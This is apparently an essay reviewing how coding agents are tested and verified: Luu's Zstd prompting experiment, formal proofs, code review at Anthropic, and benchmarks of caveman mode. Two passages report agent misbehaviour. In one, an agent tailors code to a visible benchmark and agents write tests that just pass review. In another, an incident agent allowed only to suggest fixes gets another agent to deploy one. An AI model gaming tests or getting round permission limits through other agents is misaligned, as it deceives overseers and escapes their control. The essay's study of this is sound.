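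An agent can also cheat without touching the tests, by writing code that suits those tests and little else. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, Luu describes an agent that spent a month working on a regex engine, a program that searches text for patterns. The agent could see the benchmark it was trying to improve on, and the engine became heavily specialized for it. The engine got reasonably good at other searches only after Luu warned the agent that he had a second benchmark it couldn't see. That experiment was about speed, but an agent could also tailor code to tests of correctness. Centaur's approach offers some protection, because it is hard to tailor code to tests that don't exist yet.

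Luu also warns anyone shipping hundreds or thousands of changes a day that any unenforced property of the program will quickly get worse. For instance, if the tests check only for correct answers, the program can get steadily slower while every test passes.

An impressive public example of relying on tests is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. They produced around a million lines, too many for anyone to read closely. Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version just as they had checked the Zig one. Claude Code began using the Rust version in June 2026. Nearly a month later, Willison (2026) reported that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone had otherwise noticed the change.

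Besides running tests, Sumner used adversarial review and read the agents' output for problems. He also had an unusually good set of right answers, because the old Bun already did what the new one was supposed to do. Paul Dix, a programmer Willison quotes, thinks that objecting on these grounds undersells the achievement. He thinks AI can build very complex software for anyone who can build a way to verify it. But building a way to verify it is the hard part of making most new software.

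Anthropic, which owns Bun, has the problem Luu starts from. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and that Claude writes about 80% of it. The company found that it could move only as fast as people could review code. It now has several agents review each change, each looking for a different kind of problem, and keeps human review for regulated or critical code. People also check a sample of the changes agents approve.

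Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, thinks Claude's code should meet a higher standard than code written by people. In a September 2026 comment that Willison reposted, he listed Anthropic's safeguards, which include lots of tests, fuzzers that Claude runs every day, and automated reviews for bugs and security. Anthropic therefore does much of what Luu recommends, but it uses generated tests in addition to review, and agents do most of the reviewing. Luu's employer hasn't dropped human review either.

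Anthropic's accounts of how well this works don't quite match. In Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), a conference interview from June, Cherny says review by several agents catches "pretty much every bug". Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already gotten past earlier checks, so they were probably harder to catch than average, but they are also the ones that reached users.

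### What review does besides finding bugs

Willison agrees with Luu that reading every line has never been the most effective way to validate a change, but review has other uses. The programmer Armin Ronacher, whom Willison quotes, argues that programmers used to learn how a system worked partly by having to explain their changes to each other. He says much of that was slow and wasteful, but some of it kept people in agreement about what the system was for. Centaur's 20 designers could talk to each other, whereas in a software factory there may be nobody who knows why the code looks as it does.

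A reviewer can also stop a change that works. Anthropic has an agent that investigates incidents and is allowed to suggest fixes but not deploy them. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, the agent messaged another agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review caught this, but no test of the fix would have, because the problem was that the agent had gone around its limits.

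Luu thinks software as a whole is getting worse, though there is little data on this. About a decade ago he published *One week of bugs*, a log of the bugs that were new to him in a single week, and he says he runs into more now. He gives no count for 2026, and one person's count would depend on which programs they used.

According to Clinton, however, the software company Intercom automatically approves 19% of its changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. A sensible company would start by automatically approving its safest changes, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of dropping review for the rest.

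Luu says the study that led to the fake video also showed that, even before agents, features and fixes lasted only a "fairly short" time before something broke them. He doesn't give the number, but if that is typical of companies that review their code, review wasn't protecting working features very well.

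## Getting agents to write tests that find bugs

Tests can replace review only if they are good, and the ones agents write by default aren't. In July 2026, Luu reported that everyone he had talked to who cared about testing thought that prompting an agent to "write tests" or "write more tests" produced results somewhere between worthless and marginally useful.

Em Chu, a compiler engineer, told Luu that agents seem to aim for tests "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, can fail on an unusual combination of features that each work alone. People find such bugs by trying odd things or every combination, and Chu says agents are painfully bad at both.

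Other programmers rave about the tests agents write. When Luu looked into why, he found that these people had done almost no testing before, so even a few weak tests were a big improvement. He doesn't say how many people he asked, and the explanation is convenient for him. But it is plausible, because he and they could be judging the same tests against different baselines.

He reacts similarly to fuzzers that agents write. On most projects, the fuzzers find real, often serious bugs within minutes, but they miss basic things that a person would cover even in a hurry. Agents are bad at identifying which inputs are likely to cause trouble, and even when he lists the ways an input should vary, they don't combine those variations sensibly.

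### The September experiment

In his September 2026 experiment, Luu examined whether a short instruction about testing would help agents. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had to write a decoder for the Zstd compression format in Rust. They worked from the published specification, without internet access, and got one prompt with no follow-up. Hidden tests then checked cases that a careful reader could work out from the specification.

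Each group of agents got the same task with a different instruction added, such as "Use test-driven development" or "Use Lean 4". The 26 prompt conditions included one with nothing added, which Luu calls Default, and one that added "Make no mistakes", an old joke among people who write prompts.

Four more groups each had a *skill*, a file of instructions that an agent can open when it judges them relevant. One came with the testing library Hegel, one from the security firm Trail of Bits, and one from ECC, a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub. Codex suggested these three when Luu asked it to find relevant skills. He wrote the fourth himself in about two minutes.

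Each group had 80 runs at medium effort and 80 at xhigh, for 4,800 runs in all. A run succeeded only if its program passed every hidden test. Luu's chart plots success rates on a scale from 55% to 85% and average cost per run on a scale from $3 to $8. At $5 a run, the experiment would cost $24,000, so few individuals are likely to repeat it.

His six advance predictions fared as follows:

| Prediction | Confidence | Outcome |
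|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development underperforms | 55% | Correct |
| Formal methods don't outperform | 52% | Correct, but for a different reason than he expected |
| "Make no mistakes" doesn't beat no instruction | 95% | Scored slightly higher; Luu puts this down to chance and counts himself correct |
| The ECC skill doesn't outperform | 65% | Correct |
| The Hegel skill doesn't outperform | 65% | Correct |
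| The Trail of Bits skill doesn't outperform | 55% | Correct |

The six predictions weren't independent. In each, Luu predicted that some instruction wouldn't help, and all six could come true for the same reason, which is that agents don't follow such instructions well. If they had been independent, someone with these confidence levels would get all six right only about 6% of the time. Luu also admits that two guesses he hadn't written down were wrong. He expected Lean to do well among the formal tools and his own skill to be mediocre or bad.

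### How much of the ranking is noise

Default came ninth out of the 30 groups, so 21 of the 29 additions scored worse than adding nothing. A rough calculation supports Luu's warning not to read much into the ranking.

Suppose the agents in one group have a 70% chance of writing a perfect program. With 80 runs, the standard error, or typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 80, or about 5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 7 points, so they would have to differ by about 14 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 30 groups to compare, a few pairs will differ by that much by chance.

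If all 30 groups had the same 70% chance of success, the best and worst would still differ by about 21 points on average, or roughly 80% against 60%. One reader pointed out that the worst group's error rate was twice the best group's, but chance alone could produce that, since the failure rates would be 20% and 40%. Averaging the two effort levels reduces the expected spread to about 15 points, which is still large compared with most of the gaps on the chart.

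Two pairs of groups turned out to be near duplicates, which makes the results a little more informative. Agents told to make no mistakes behaved just like Default agents, so Luu effectively ran Default twice, and both groups scored above average. Every agent told to use property-based testing chose the Proptest library, which already had its own group, and both of those groups scored well above average. Each pair has 320 runs, with a standard error of about 2.6 points. Giving no extra instruction is therefore probably a reasonable choice, and Proptest probably does no harm, but it is less clear whether Proptest is better than no extra instruction.

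Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task. It compares four ways of using models to find *logic bugs*, which break a program's own implicit rules without crashing it. The simplest methods worked best.

### What agents did with the instructions

Luu also examined what the agents did, which is better evidence than the ranking. Most of them wrote their usual tests and added a superficial version of whatever technique he had asked for.

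In *test-driven development* (TDD), a programmer writes a small test that fails, writes just enough code to make it pass, and repeats. In 67 of the 160 runs where agents were told to use TDD, the agent had at least one failing test before it wrote much of the program, compared with none of the Default runs. TDD agents also wrote twice as many tests. But only a few worked in the small steps that TDD calls for, and the extra tests tended to miss the hard cases. TDD also did poorly when Luu tried it on the specification for IMAP, a protocol for reading email.

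Luu's friend Yossi Kreinin suggests that people who write tests first don't yet know which parts will be hard. After writing the code, they can tell which parts look obviously right and aim their tests at the parts that might not work. Kreinin is less sure that this applies to agents. A programmer who discussed the results online described another way to follow test-driven development without getting much from it. When asked for a screen with a "Send" button, an agent first wrote a test that the button existed, then added the button. It never tested when sending should be allowed or what should happen if sending failed.

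Telling agents to use Rust's built-in test framework didn't improve correctness either, though they wrote twice as many tests as usual at medium effort and 25% more at xhigh. Many important tests were missing or had the wrong expected output. Kreinin thinks hand-written examples encourage this in both people and machines, because it is easy to run the code, copy its output into the test and decide that it looks right. Generated inputs rule out that shortcut, so whoever writes the test has to think about what "correct" means.

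But agents used generated inputs badly too. Of the 160 runs with QuickCheck, a well-known library for property-based testing, 63 checked only one property. Many agents also fed the decoder purely random bytes, the same mistake that spoiled most of the fuzzing runs. Proptest did somewhat better, partly because of *shrinking*. When a test fails, the library searches for a simpler input that also fails, which makes the bug easier to understand.

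*Differential testing* compares the outputs of two independently written programs, as chip engineers do with a reference model. It seems well suited to agents, whose results vary from run to run. Of the 160 agents told to use it, 135 did something like it, but none wrote two complete decoders. They usually wrote the same piece of code twice, with the same bug in both copies.

*Metamorphic testing* checks whether the output changes as expected when the input changes in a known way. For example, Zstd allows blocks of data that a decoder should skip, so inserting one shouldn't affect the result. Agents did test this sensible rule, but their bugs were elsewhere. Luu compares them to the man in the joke who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

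He also told one group to audit the code after writing it. In 151 of 160 runs, the agent said it had found a problem and changed the code. This group had the best score at xhigh but a below-average score at medium, and the audits added a lot to the cost. Many agents made the same mistake in the audit that they had made in the code. The 42 that brought in a separate agent did worse than the others, perhaps because they were already struggling when they brought it in.

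Chu spends most of her tokens on audits and finds them useful, but she forbids the agent to delegate the work to other agents or run any code because, she says, it otherwise doesn't read the code carefully. She says she hasn't measured this effect. Her ban on running code is in tension with Luu's finding that running code is the best check on an agent's explanation of a bug. The two can be compatible, since an agent might reason better when it has to read the code but still need a test to settle whether it is right.

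### Tests that a wrong program passes

Zstd stores some of its data so that the decoder has to read the bits backwards from the end. Agents often got this wrong. In one medium-effort run, the agent correctly identified the reversed order as a risk, worked out the right behavior separately, audited its code and wrote a relevant test. The program was still wrong, but the test passed because its data was a palindrome.

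If the stored bits are 1, 1, 0, a correct decoder reads 0, 1, 1 and a decoder that starts at the wrong end reads 1, 1, 0, so a test with these bits exposes the bug. If the stored bits are 1, 0, 1, both decoders read 1, 0, 1, so the test misses the bug.

Random data would nearly always avoid this problem, since only one in 256 random strings of 16 bits is a palindrome. But the test also needs a correct answer to compare with. If an agent writes its own encoder that reverses the order in the same way, the two mistakes will cancel out and decoding will return the original data.

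Luu found the same weakness in tests of another feature. Zstd can split some of its data into four compressed streams, with a table that a decoder uses to find each one. Several agents tested this with four identical streams, so a decoder that mixed them up would still pass.

Another common mistake involved a formula for combining two bytes, `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`. The middle term is the second byte times 256, and the last is 32,512. Many agents wrote `|` in place of the final plus sign. The `|` operator compares two binary numbers and outputs a 1 in each position where either has a 1, so it matches addition only if the numbers never have a 1 in the same position. With a first byte of 0 and a second byte of 1, the right answer is 32,768, but the agents' version gives 32,512. The two formulas agree only when the second byte is 0 or 128, so almost any test value would have caught the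 bug.

### Proofs of irrelevant facts

Formal methods are supposed to do better than examples, because a proof can cover every possible input. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for LLMs. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because a small, reliable program called a *proof checker* rejects any invalid proof and the agent has to try again.

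The agents in the September experiment wasted this advantage. They used Verus, a tool for proving that Rust code matches a specification, to prove general facts connected with Zstd, but proved nothing about the decoder's own code. One agent assumed that three numbers were greater than zero and no larger than a limit, then proved the same thing. The checker accepted the proof because it was valid.

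Agents using Lean 4, a system for writing mathematical proofs, mostly proved facts about arithmetic in places where bugs were unlikely. Other agents used an *SMT solver*, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of conditions. Some of these agents proved properties related to the two-byte formula and then wrote the faulty version anyway.

Alloy, TLA+ and Spin search a simplified model of a program for situations that break a rule. Nearly every agent told to use TLA+ built a model, but Luu found no case in which a model led to a change in the Rust code. In one Alloy run, a number in the model could grow too large for 8 bits. The agent added code to prevent this, although the real program used 64-bit numbers and could never have had the problem.

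Kani, which can check the actual Rust code for all inputs up to a set limit, found one real, non-trivial bug in 160 runs. That rate is poor, but this was one of the few times a formal tool found a bug that mattered.

Short prompts have produced better results elsewhere. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who asked Opus 5.5 to describe the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including *race conditions*, which depend on the order in which simultaneous operations finish. TLA+ has long been good at finding such bugs, whereas Luu's agents mostly misread a specification or made a mistake in a formula. Cherny also had a newer model and existing code to examine. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they say a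 run like this can't establish that the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing what to prove and how to model the program.

### How Anthropic got useful proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a much more successful use of formal methods. Anthropic researchers worked with the company Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

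The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. They already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass generated input to part of a library. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers converted these tests automatically into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to 64 MB could make the program fail. In the process, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

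The most important difference from Luu's experiment is that Claude didn't choose what to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers required proof that all 239 fuzz tests exit normally, without crashing, causing a memory error or failing an assertion, which is a check written into the code. The proof had to cover the compiled program itself. An agent couldn't meet these requirements by restating its assumptions or by proving something about a simplified model.

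The amount of work was also very different. The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per fuzz test. Luu's agents had a few dollars to read a specification, write a decoder and test it, and they turned to the formal tools only after writing much of the program and its ordinary tests.

However, a proof that a program never crashes wouldn't have caught most of the bugs Luu describes. A decoder that reads its bits in the wrong order can return the wrong data and exit normally. Catching that takes a proof that the program follows the specification. OpenNET reports that Claude has also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, an older compression format, conforms to its published standard. So an expert who asked for the right theorem about Zstd might get a very different result from someone who types "Use Lean 4".

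Other projects have also relied on people to decide what to prove. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program running on Linux, on the kind of processor found in most PCs. The project combined leading AI models with "expert human guidance". Agents may be able to make more of these decisions themselves, though. ScienceToStartup summarizes an evaluation that required Claude Code to write specifications. It wrote arguably valid ones for 98.8% of the problems, and 81.3% also passed a stricter automatic comparison.

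*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that have been proved. When proofs took experts years, readers could assume that nobody had bothered to prove something trivial. They can't when an agent can produce a proof in minutes. The proof also depends on a description of the machine, which readers have to trust. In the Anthropic project, that description includes a model of the processor and of how Linux runs a program. Keles finds a bug report easier to trust because a person can understand and check it.

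### Why the ready-made skills didn't help

The three skills that Codex recommended all scored below Default. The one for Hegel was long, and it raised the average cost of a run by 26% at medium effort and 41% at xhigh. More than half of the increase at medium came from rereading the instructions. The rest came from extra work that the skill required, mostly writing more of the kinds of tests that agents already wrote too often.

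Agents also didn't reliably open the skills. Only 108 of 160 read the one from Trail of Bits. That skill recommended Proptest but required approval before adding a new library. Nobody was there to give approval, so the agents didn't use Proptest.

ECC's score is misleading. It did almost as well as Default, but seven of its 160 agents never opened the skill and nine opened it late, and all 16 wrote perfect programs. Among the rest, Luu found that the earlier an agent read the skill, the worse it tended to do. He concludes that the skill was harmful.

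The adjustment makes little difference. If ECC's overall success rate was 70%, then 112 of its 160 runs were perfect. Taking out the 16 leaves 96 of 144, or 67%, and a drop of three points is well within the noise. He also decided which runs counted as "late" after the experiment, and the agents that skipped the skill may have differed in other ways. His reading of what the agents did supports his conclusion better. Those that read ECC's instructions on TDD wrote many small tests of little value, much like the agents he had told to use TDD.

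Luu thinks these skills fail because they read like tutorials for people. A model's training already covers roughly what property-based testing is, so explaining it again uses tokens and may push the agent in an unintended direction. He would write only what the agent should do differently. Official skills from a large AI lab and another company also made results worse in two further experiments, which he hasn't described in detail.

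His own skill had five short instructions. In the first, he asked the agent to list likely mistakes and alternative readings of the specification, then find a check that would give different results for them, preferably using asymmetric examples. This is the right fix for tests that use palindromes or identical streams. In others, he asked for structured random inputs and asked agents to work out risky parts again in a fresh context, without seeing their earlier code.

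This skill had the highest score of the 30 groups, but that alone is weak evidence that it helped, since one group had to come first. It also didn't work as intended. Agents almost never used a fresh context, and the palindrome run came from this group. More of their random tests were meaningful, but the tests were still worse than Luu would expect from a person. Agents also wrote the random tests from scratch, and he thinks telling them to use Proptest would be an easy improvement.

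The experiment still made Luu more optimistic about skills for personal use, because they failed in predictable ways. He is more doubtful about a testing skill for everyone. Some of his own reliable prompts stopped working when he moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6.

### Objections to the experiment

Some programmers who discussed the results online thought the prompts were too thin for the results to show anything about the techniques. They argued that nobody expects good results from just giving an agent a theorem prover, and that it would be more interesting to have a person write part of the specification first. This does limit what the results show, and Luu agrees. He didn't break the results down further because he saw little point in comparing agents that use one tool badly with agents that use another badly. The experiment tested whether naming a technique is enough to get good results,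 and for this model and task it usually wasn't.

Another objection was that testing depends on how the code is organized, which Luu didn't control. The same agent wrote the program and the tests in each run, so every group was equally free to organize its code, and the comparison is fair in that respect. But the results may not carry over to a large existing program, where an agent must work with a structure it didn't choose.

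The complaint about *mutation testing* is harder to answer. This technique makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and reveals a gap in the tests if none of them fail. Agents told to use it mostly wrote normal tests and made a few changes by hand. Critics asked why Luu hadn't used a tool that makes the changes automatically and fails the build if the tests miss too many of them, since an agent can't ignore a failed build as it can an instruction. Using such a tool would go beyond prompting, so it would test something different, and probably more useful.

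Luu also tested only one model, and his main results come from one task, zstd, which has an unusually clear specification and requires a lot of work with individual bits. He left out most of the experimental details so that he could publish quickly, and a couple of striking early results turned out to come from errors in the setup. He originally had agents prepare the task for his comparison of programming languages, and he expects that it still has flaws.

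### Whether labs could train agents to test

AI companies improve models partly with *training environments*, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. The model tries a task many times, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Agents have become good at making programs faster, and Luu thinks this is because speed is easy to measure and companies can create many such tasks. He wonders why they haven't done the same for testing.

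One reader answered that speed can be measured with a number, while nobody has a comparable measure of how well someone has tested a program. A lab could create one based on mutation testing, by planting known bugs in working programs and scoring an agent on how many its tests catch, with a penalty for tests that fail on the correct version. The planted bugs would have to resemble the mistakes agents make, or the agent would only learn to catch artificial ones.

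When Luu asked ChatGPT to check his post, it objected that such environments exist and linked to three papers. According to Luu, all three describe training agents to write ordinary unit tests. He thinks this may be part of the problem, since teams that care most about correctness generally rely on other methods. He can't see how the labs train their agents, but he suspects that few people there know those methods.

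### Setting up the structure first

Agents do better when they have a procedure to follow. The agent that Maaz and colleagues built for Python packages only looked for bugs in existing code. It read the code and its documentation, proposed properties, wrote tests for them and ran them. If a test passed, the agent had to check whether it tested anything worthwhile. In one run, the agent noticed that it had wrapped a whole test in code that suppressed errors. When it removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug. Maaz and colleagues think models are particularly good at inferring what properties code should have from clues such as function names and comments. They used older models than Luu did, so the procedure and the narrower task probably explain much of the difference in results.

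Luu guides agents until a project has a reasonable structure for testing and for sorting failures. He finds that they can then add to it fairly well without much supervision. He looks at their work and types a few more sentences, which he says often gets good results quickly. With Zstd, he would spend a few minutes on the structure of the format and give the agents instructions specific to it.

The programmer Jamie Brandon has had the same experience with *snapshot testing*, which compares a program's output with a saved copy that someone has approved. On one project, agents using several models said they were writing snapshot tests but wrote unit tests instead. On another, Brandon got reasonable tests of the whole program only after moving them into a separate crate (a Rust code package). He also told agents to keep the tests there and not change the program's public interface, by adding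 instructions to AGENTS.md, a file that coding agents read when they work in a project.

A crate can use only what another crate makes public, so an agent working in the test crate can't easily write a small test of an internal function and has to run the program roughly as a user would. Brandon prefers to write much of the code by hand, while Luu leaves most of the test code to agents. Luu doesn't think this difference matters as long as someone sets up a sensible structure.

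Even a good structure has gaps, and agents are bad at finding them, so Luu also uses customers' complaints. When his support-ticket pipeline fixes a bug, it also tries to extend the generated tests so that they would have found that bug, and perhaps others like it. He says this works "ok-ish", and he hasn't managed to get agents to keep improving the tests without such outside feedback.

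## Finding out whether a prompt trick or setting helps

Programmers constantly recommend prompts and skills to each other, usually with much less evidence than Luu's September experiment provides. Luu says that when he looks into a recommendation, he almost never finds good information on whether to adopt it. His main example in the July essay is *caveman mode*, a skill that makes an agent write in terse, broken English.

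Barry Buck gives an example in his article about it for the news site IT-Online. When asked about a login problem, Claude normally says it would be happy to help and then takes a few sentences to reach the likely cause. In caveman mode it answers, "Bug in auth middleware. Token expiry check use < not <=."

The project's front page variously claimed 75%, 65% and 50% reductions in tokens, and three times the speed. Several of Luu's colleagues recommended it. He found a Reddit thread where two of the three top comments praised it, though one of those commenters admitted having no way to compare before and after. A popular programming YouTuber said it worked quite well. Luu asked in a chat at work whether anyone had done a comparison, and someone linked to an analysis that claimed a big win but was AI-written spam with many errors. When Luu pointed this out, the colleague said they had only skimmed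 it.

The creator of caveman mode had already told an online forum that it was intended as a joke. The 75% came from preliminary testing, and the skill was meant to shorten only the visible text, not the model's hidden reasoning. But by June, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Making Claude and Codex Talk Like Cavemen* (2026), companies were using it to control their AI bills, and a senior OpenAI employee had contributed code.

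The project did have a benchmark. According to pantheon-org's *juliusbrussee-caveman*, a script sends ten fixed developer tasks directly to Claude, three times with caveman mode and three times without, and compares the median number of output tokens. There is no harness, so the model just writes an answer, whereas a coding agent mostly outputs code and commands, which caveman mode leaves unchanged.

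### Luu's three small benchmarks

Luu wanted to know what happened on longer tasks. In two of his three benchmarks, an agent has to speed up WebAssembly code for bzip2, a widely used compression format. WebAssembly is a low-level format that browsers can run quickly. The two benchmarks together cover compression and decompression. A score of 1.0 means the agent's version is as fast as the original, and a lower score means it is slower. The third benchmark is the Lost Cities player.

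He started with the first bzip2 task and GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort. The averages changed a lot as he added runs:

| Runs of each | Speed-up, caveman vs. standard | Cost, caveman vs. standard | Minutes, caveman vs. standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.027 vs. 0.987 | $12.10 vs. $23.10 | 9 vs. 14 |
| 2 | 1.0 vs. 1.0 | $12.45 vs. $40.38 | 9 vs. 18 |
| 50 | 1.03 vs. 1.01 | $17.97 vs. $24.21 | 14 vs. 17 |

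After two runs, caveman mode looked 69% cheaper, almost exactly what the project advertised. Most of that difference came from one expensive standard run. The first standard run cost $23.10 and the two averaged $40.38, so the second must have cost $57.66. After 50 runs, the saving had fallen to 26%.

Someone who stopped after two runs could have honestly reported that the advertised saving was real. People are also more likely to post a striking early result than a dull one, so the claims that spread tend to be too large even if everyone reports honestly.

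### How many runs it takes

Luu gives the standard deviation between runs on this task as 0.075. If the results follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them fall within 0.075 of the average.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so for 50 runs it is 0.075 / √50, or about 0.011. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.075 × √(2/50), or 0.015.

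The measured difference was 0.02, or 1.3 times its standard error. If caveman mode had no effect on speed, it would still come out ahead by at least that much by chance about 9% of the time. This roughly matches the p-value of 0.1 that Luu got from a script written by GPT-5.5, and the match is inexact because the published averages are rounded. If the script counted differences in either direction, the p-value would be 0.18 for a difference of exactly 0.02, but 0.1 for a difference of 0.025.

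The script also estimated a 95.8% probability that caveman mode gives faster code. This figure comes from the same 100 runs as the p-value of 0.1, though it sounds much more convincing.

A common rule of thumb for planning a test is to run each prompt 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² times. With a standard deviation of 0.075, detecting a true difference of 0.02 takes 16 × (0.075 / 0.02)², or 225, runs with each prompt. That many runs gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms in either direction. With 50 runs, the chance is about 27%. These figures assume that the runs are independent, that both prompts have the same standard deviation and that the averages follow a bell curve.

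At the average costs in the table, 450 runs would cost about $9,500. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many runs.

The cost saving was easier to detect. Luu's p-value for cost was 0.005, which implies a standard deviation of $11 or $12 per run. The $6.24 difference is about half a standard deviation, compared with about a quarter for the difference in speed. By the same rule, detecting the saving takes roughly 55 runs with each prompt, so Luu ran about enough. But costs don't fit a bell curve very well, since a run can't cost less than nothing and occasionally costs several times the usual amount, so a small sample can be more misleading about cost than the formula suggests.

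If caveman mode really improved the score by 0.02, the standard prompt would score better about 43% of the time when each prompt is run once. Even the best and worst GPT setups Luu tested on this task, which averaged 1.055 and 0.986, were less than one standard deviation apart. If both vary as much as GPT-5.5 xhigh, the worst setup would score better than the best about a quarter of the time when each is run once.

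Luu, citing from memory, credits WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg with a comparison to gamblers who wear lucky socks. Max Bittker has seen people get excited about a new model and then discover they were still using the old one.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect, but something other than the trick may have caused them. Luu's agents used to break the rules in his AGENTS.md file a few times a day. Yossi Kreinin suggested adding a note telling them to reread their instructions after *compaction*, when the harness shortens a long transcript to make room. The violations fell to one every week or two. Such a big drop is unlikely to be chance, but Luu was comparing earlier weeks with later ones, and AI companies update their tools all the time. He says the note may have been a placebo, and he no longer seems to need it. He could have tested the note by running some agents with it and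 some without it during the same weeks.

### Why Luu dropped caveman mode

On the other two benchmarks, GPT-5.5 xhigh tended to produce worse results in caveman mode. These are the probabilities that Luu's script gave for caveman mode being better:

| Benchmark | Quality of result | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bzip2 task | 0.958 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Second bzip2 task | 0.17 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
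| Lost Cities | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

A probability of 0.04 means the script calculated a 96% chance that caveman mode made the Lost Cities player worse. The evidence for this is about as strong as the evidence that caveman mode helped on the first task. The saving was also much less certain for Lost Cities.

Luu then tried GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at every effort level. Caveman mode generally improved results on the first task and mostly made them worse on the other two. Its effect on cost also varied. The average differences were so small that he decided it wasn't worth using.

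He could have run the first task a thousand times without learning this. Suppose someone tests a trick on *T* tasks, with *n* runs of each prompt per task. The variance (the square of the standard error) of the average difference is roughly

(*b*² + 2*s*²/*n*) / *T*

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *b* is how much the trick's true effect differs from task to task. Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term, while increasing *T* shrinks both. With a fixed budget, it is therefore better to try a trick once on each of 50 tasks than 50 times on one, if the tasks cost about the same and are equally easy to set up.

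Luu's three tasks, two of them closely related, are weak in this respect. He says he would have spent a few more minutes on them if he had planned to publish the results. Even the 15 seconds or so he spent on each one mattered, since the benchmarks that agents made without any supervision were worthless.

The first task is also a poor test of whether a prompt trick helps, because the agent barely makes progress on it. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 xhigh made the code only 1% faster on average. Given the spread between runs, that means about 45% of its attempts made the code slower. Luu says a person could get much better results by hand or by giving the agent specific directions.

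Still, the three benchmark tasks were enough for his decision. He only needed to know whether caveman mode had a large, reliable benefit, and the results made that unlikely.

### Other tests of caveman mode

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested caveman mode on many more tasks. Its *Does Speaking to Agents Like Cavemen Really Save 65% of Tokens?* (2026) describes running Claude Code, with the model Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort, on 86 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, once with caveman mode and once without. In the 82 usable pairs, caveman mode reduced output by 8.5%, from 592,000 tokens to 542,000.

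If caveman mode cuts prose by 65% and leaves everything else alone, a saving of 8.5% means that prose made up about 13% of the output. The advertised figure could be roughly right for answers to questions but wrong for coding agents. JetBrains forced the agent to use caveman mode throughout, so it regards 8.5% as the most a user could expect.

Like Luu, JetBrains got a more dramatic result at first. A trial with ten tasks showed a 29.5% saving, but the figure was 6.7% when JetBrains repeated those tasks three times. In the same small trial, caveman mode also seemed to make the agent's work much worse, with an average score of 0.25 with it and 0.38 without it. In the full test, the scores were 0.31 and 0.33.

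JetBrains concludes that caveman mode caused no detectable loss of quality. Caveman mode scored higher on 8 tasks, lower on 10 and the same on 64. Since only 18 tasks differed, it would have had to score lower on at least 14 of them to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The result makes a big loss unlikely, but the test could easily have missed a small one.

The total cost was 11.6% higher with caveman mode because of one task. Its transcript got so long that a higher price applied, and it cost $8.29 with caveman mode, compared with $0.33 without it. Excluding that task, the totals are $32.31 with caveman mode and $36.06 without it, a saving of about 10%. The same task had been unusually expensive without caveman mode in an earlier run, so JetBrains attributes the extra cost to the task rather than to caveman mode.

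JetBrains warns readers never to trust a test with one run per task, but its own main result comes from running each of 82 tasks once. Averaging over that many tasks makes the result more trustworthy than the warning implies.

Luu's 26% saving on the first bzip2 task is harder to explain with shorter prose alone. His agents may also have taken fewer steps, or high effort may produce more text to cut. JetBrains tested a different model at low effort, so the two results don't conflict.

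Even if terse answers are useful, people may not need a skill to get them. The developer max-t-dev compared several versions of caveman mode with adding "be brief." to the prompt. Over 24 prompts, answers averaged 419 tokens with "be brief." and 401 to 449 with caveman mode. The quality scores were 0.985 with "be brief." and 0.970 to 0.976 with caveman mode. The test had only 120 answers, one per prompt and version, so it can't establish which is better, but it suggests that any difference is small for this kind of question.

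By November 2026, the project had its own harness and was publishing more careful results. The project page, *caveman*, reports a cost of $5.19 per solved task with Opus 5.5, compared with $6.04 for Claude Code. That is 14% less, but the page gives a 95% interval from 30% less to 2% more and calls the two level "within noise". It also says the tested build used three settings that are off in the released app. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the project reports costs 21% lower than Codex's. These results compare entire harnesses, so they don't show how much of the saving comes from terse writing.

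### More effort can make results worse

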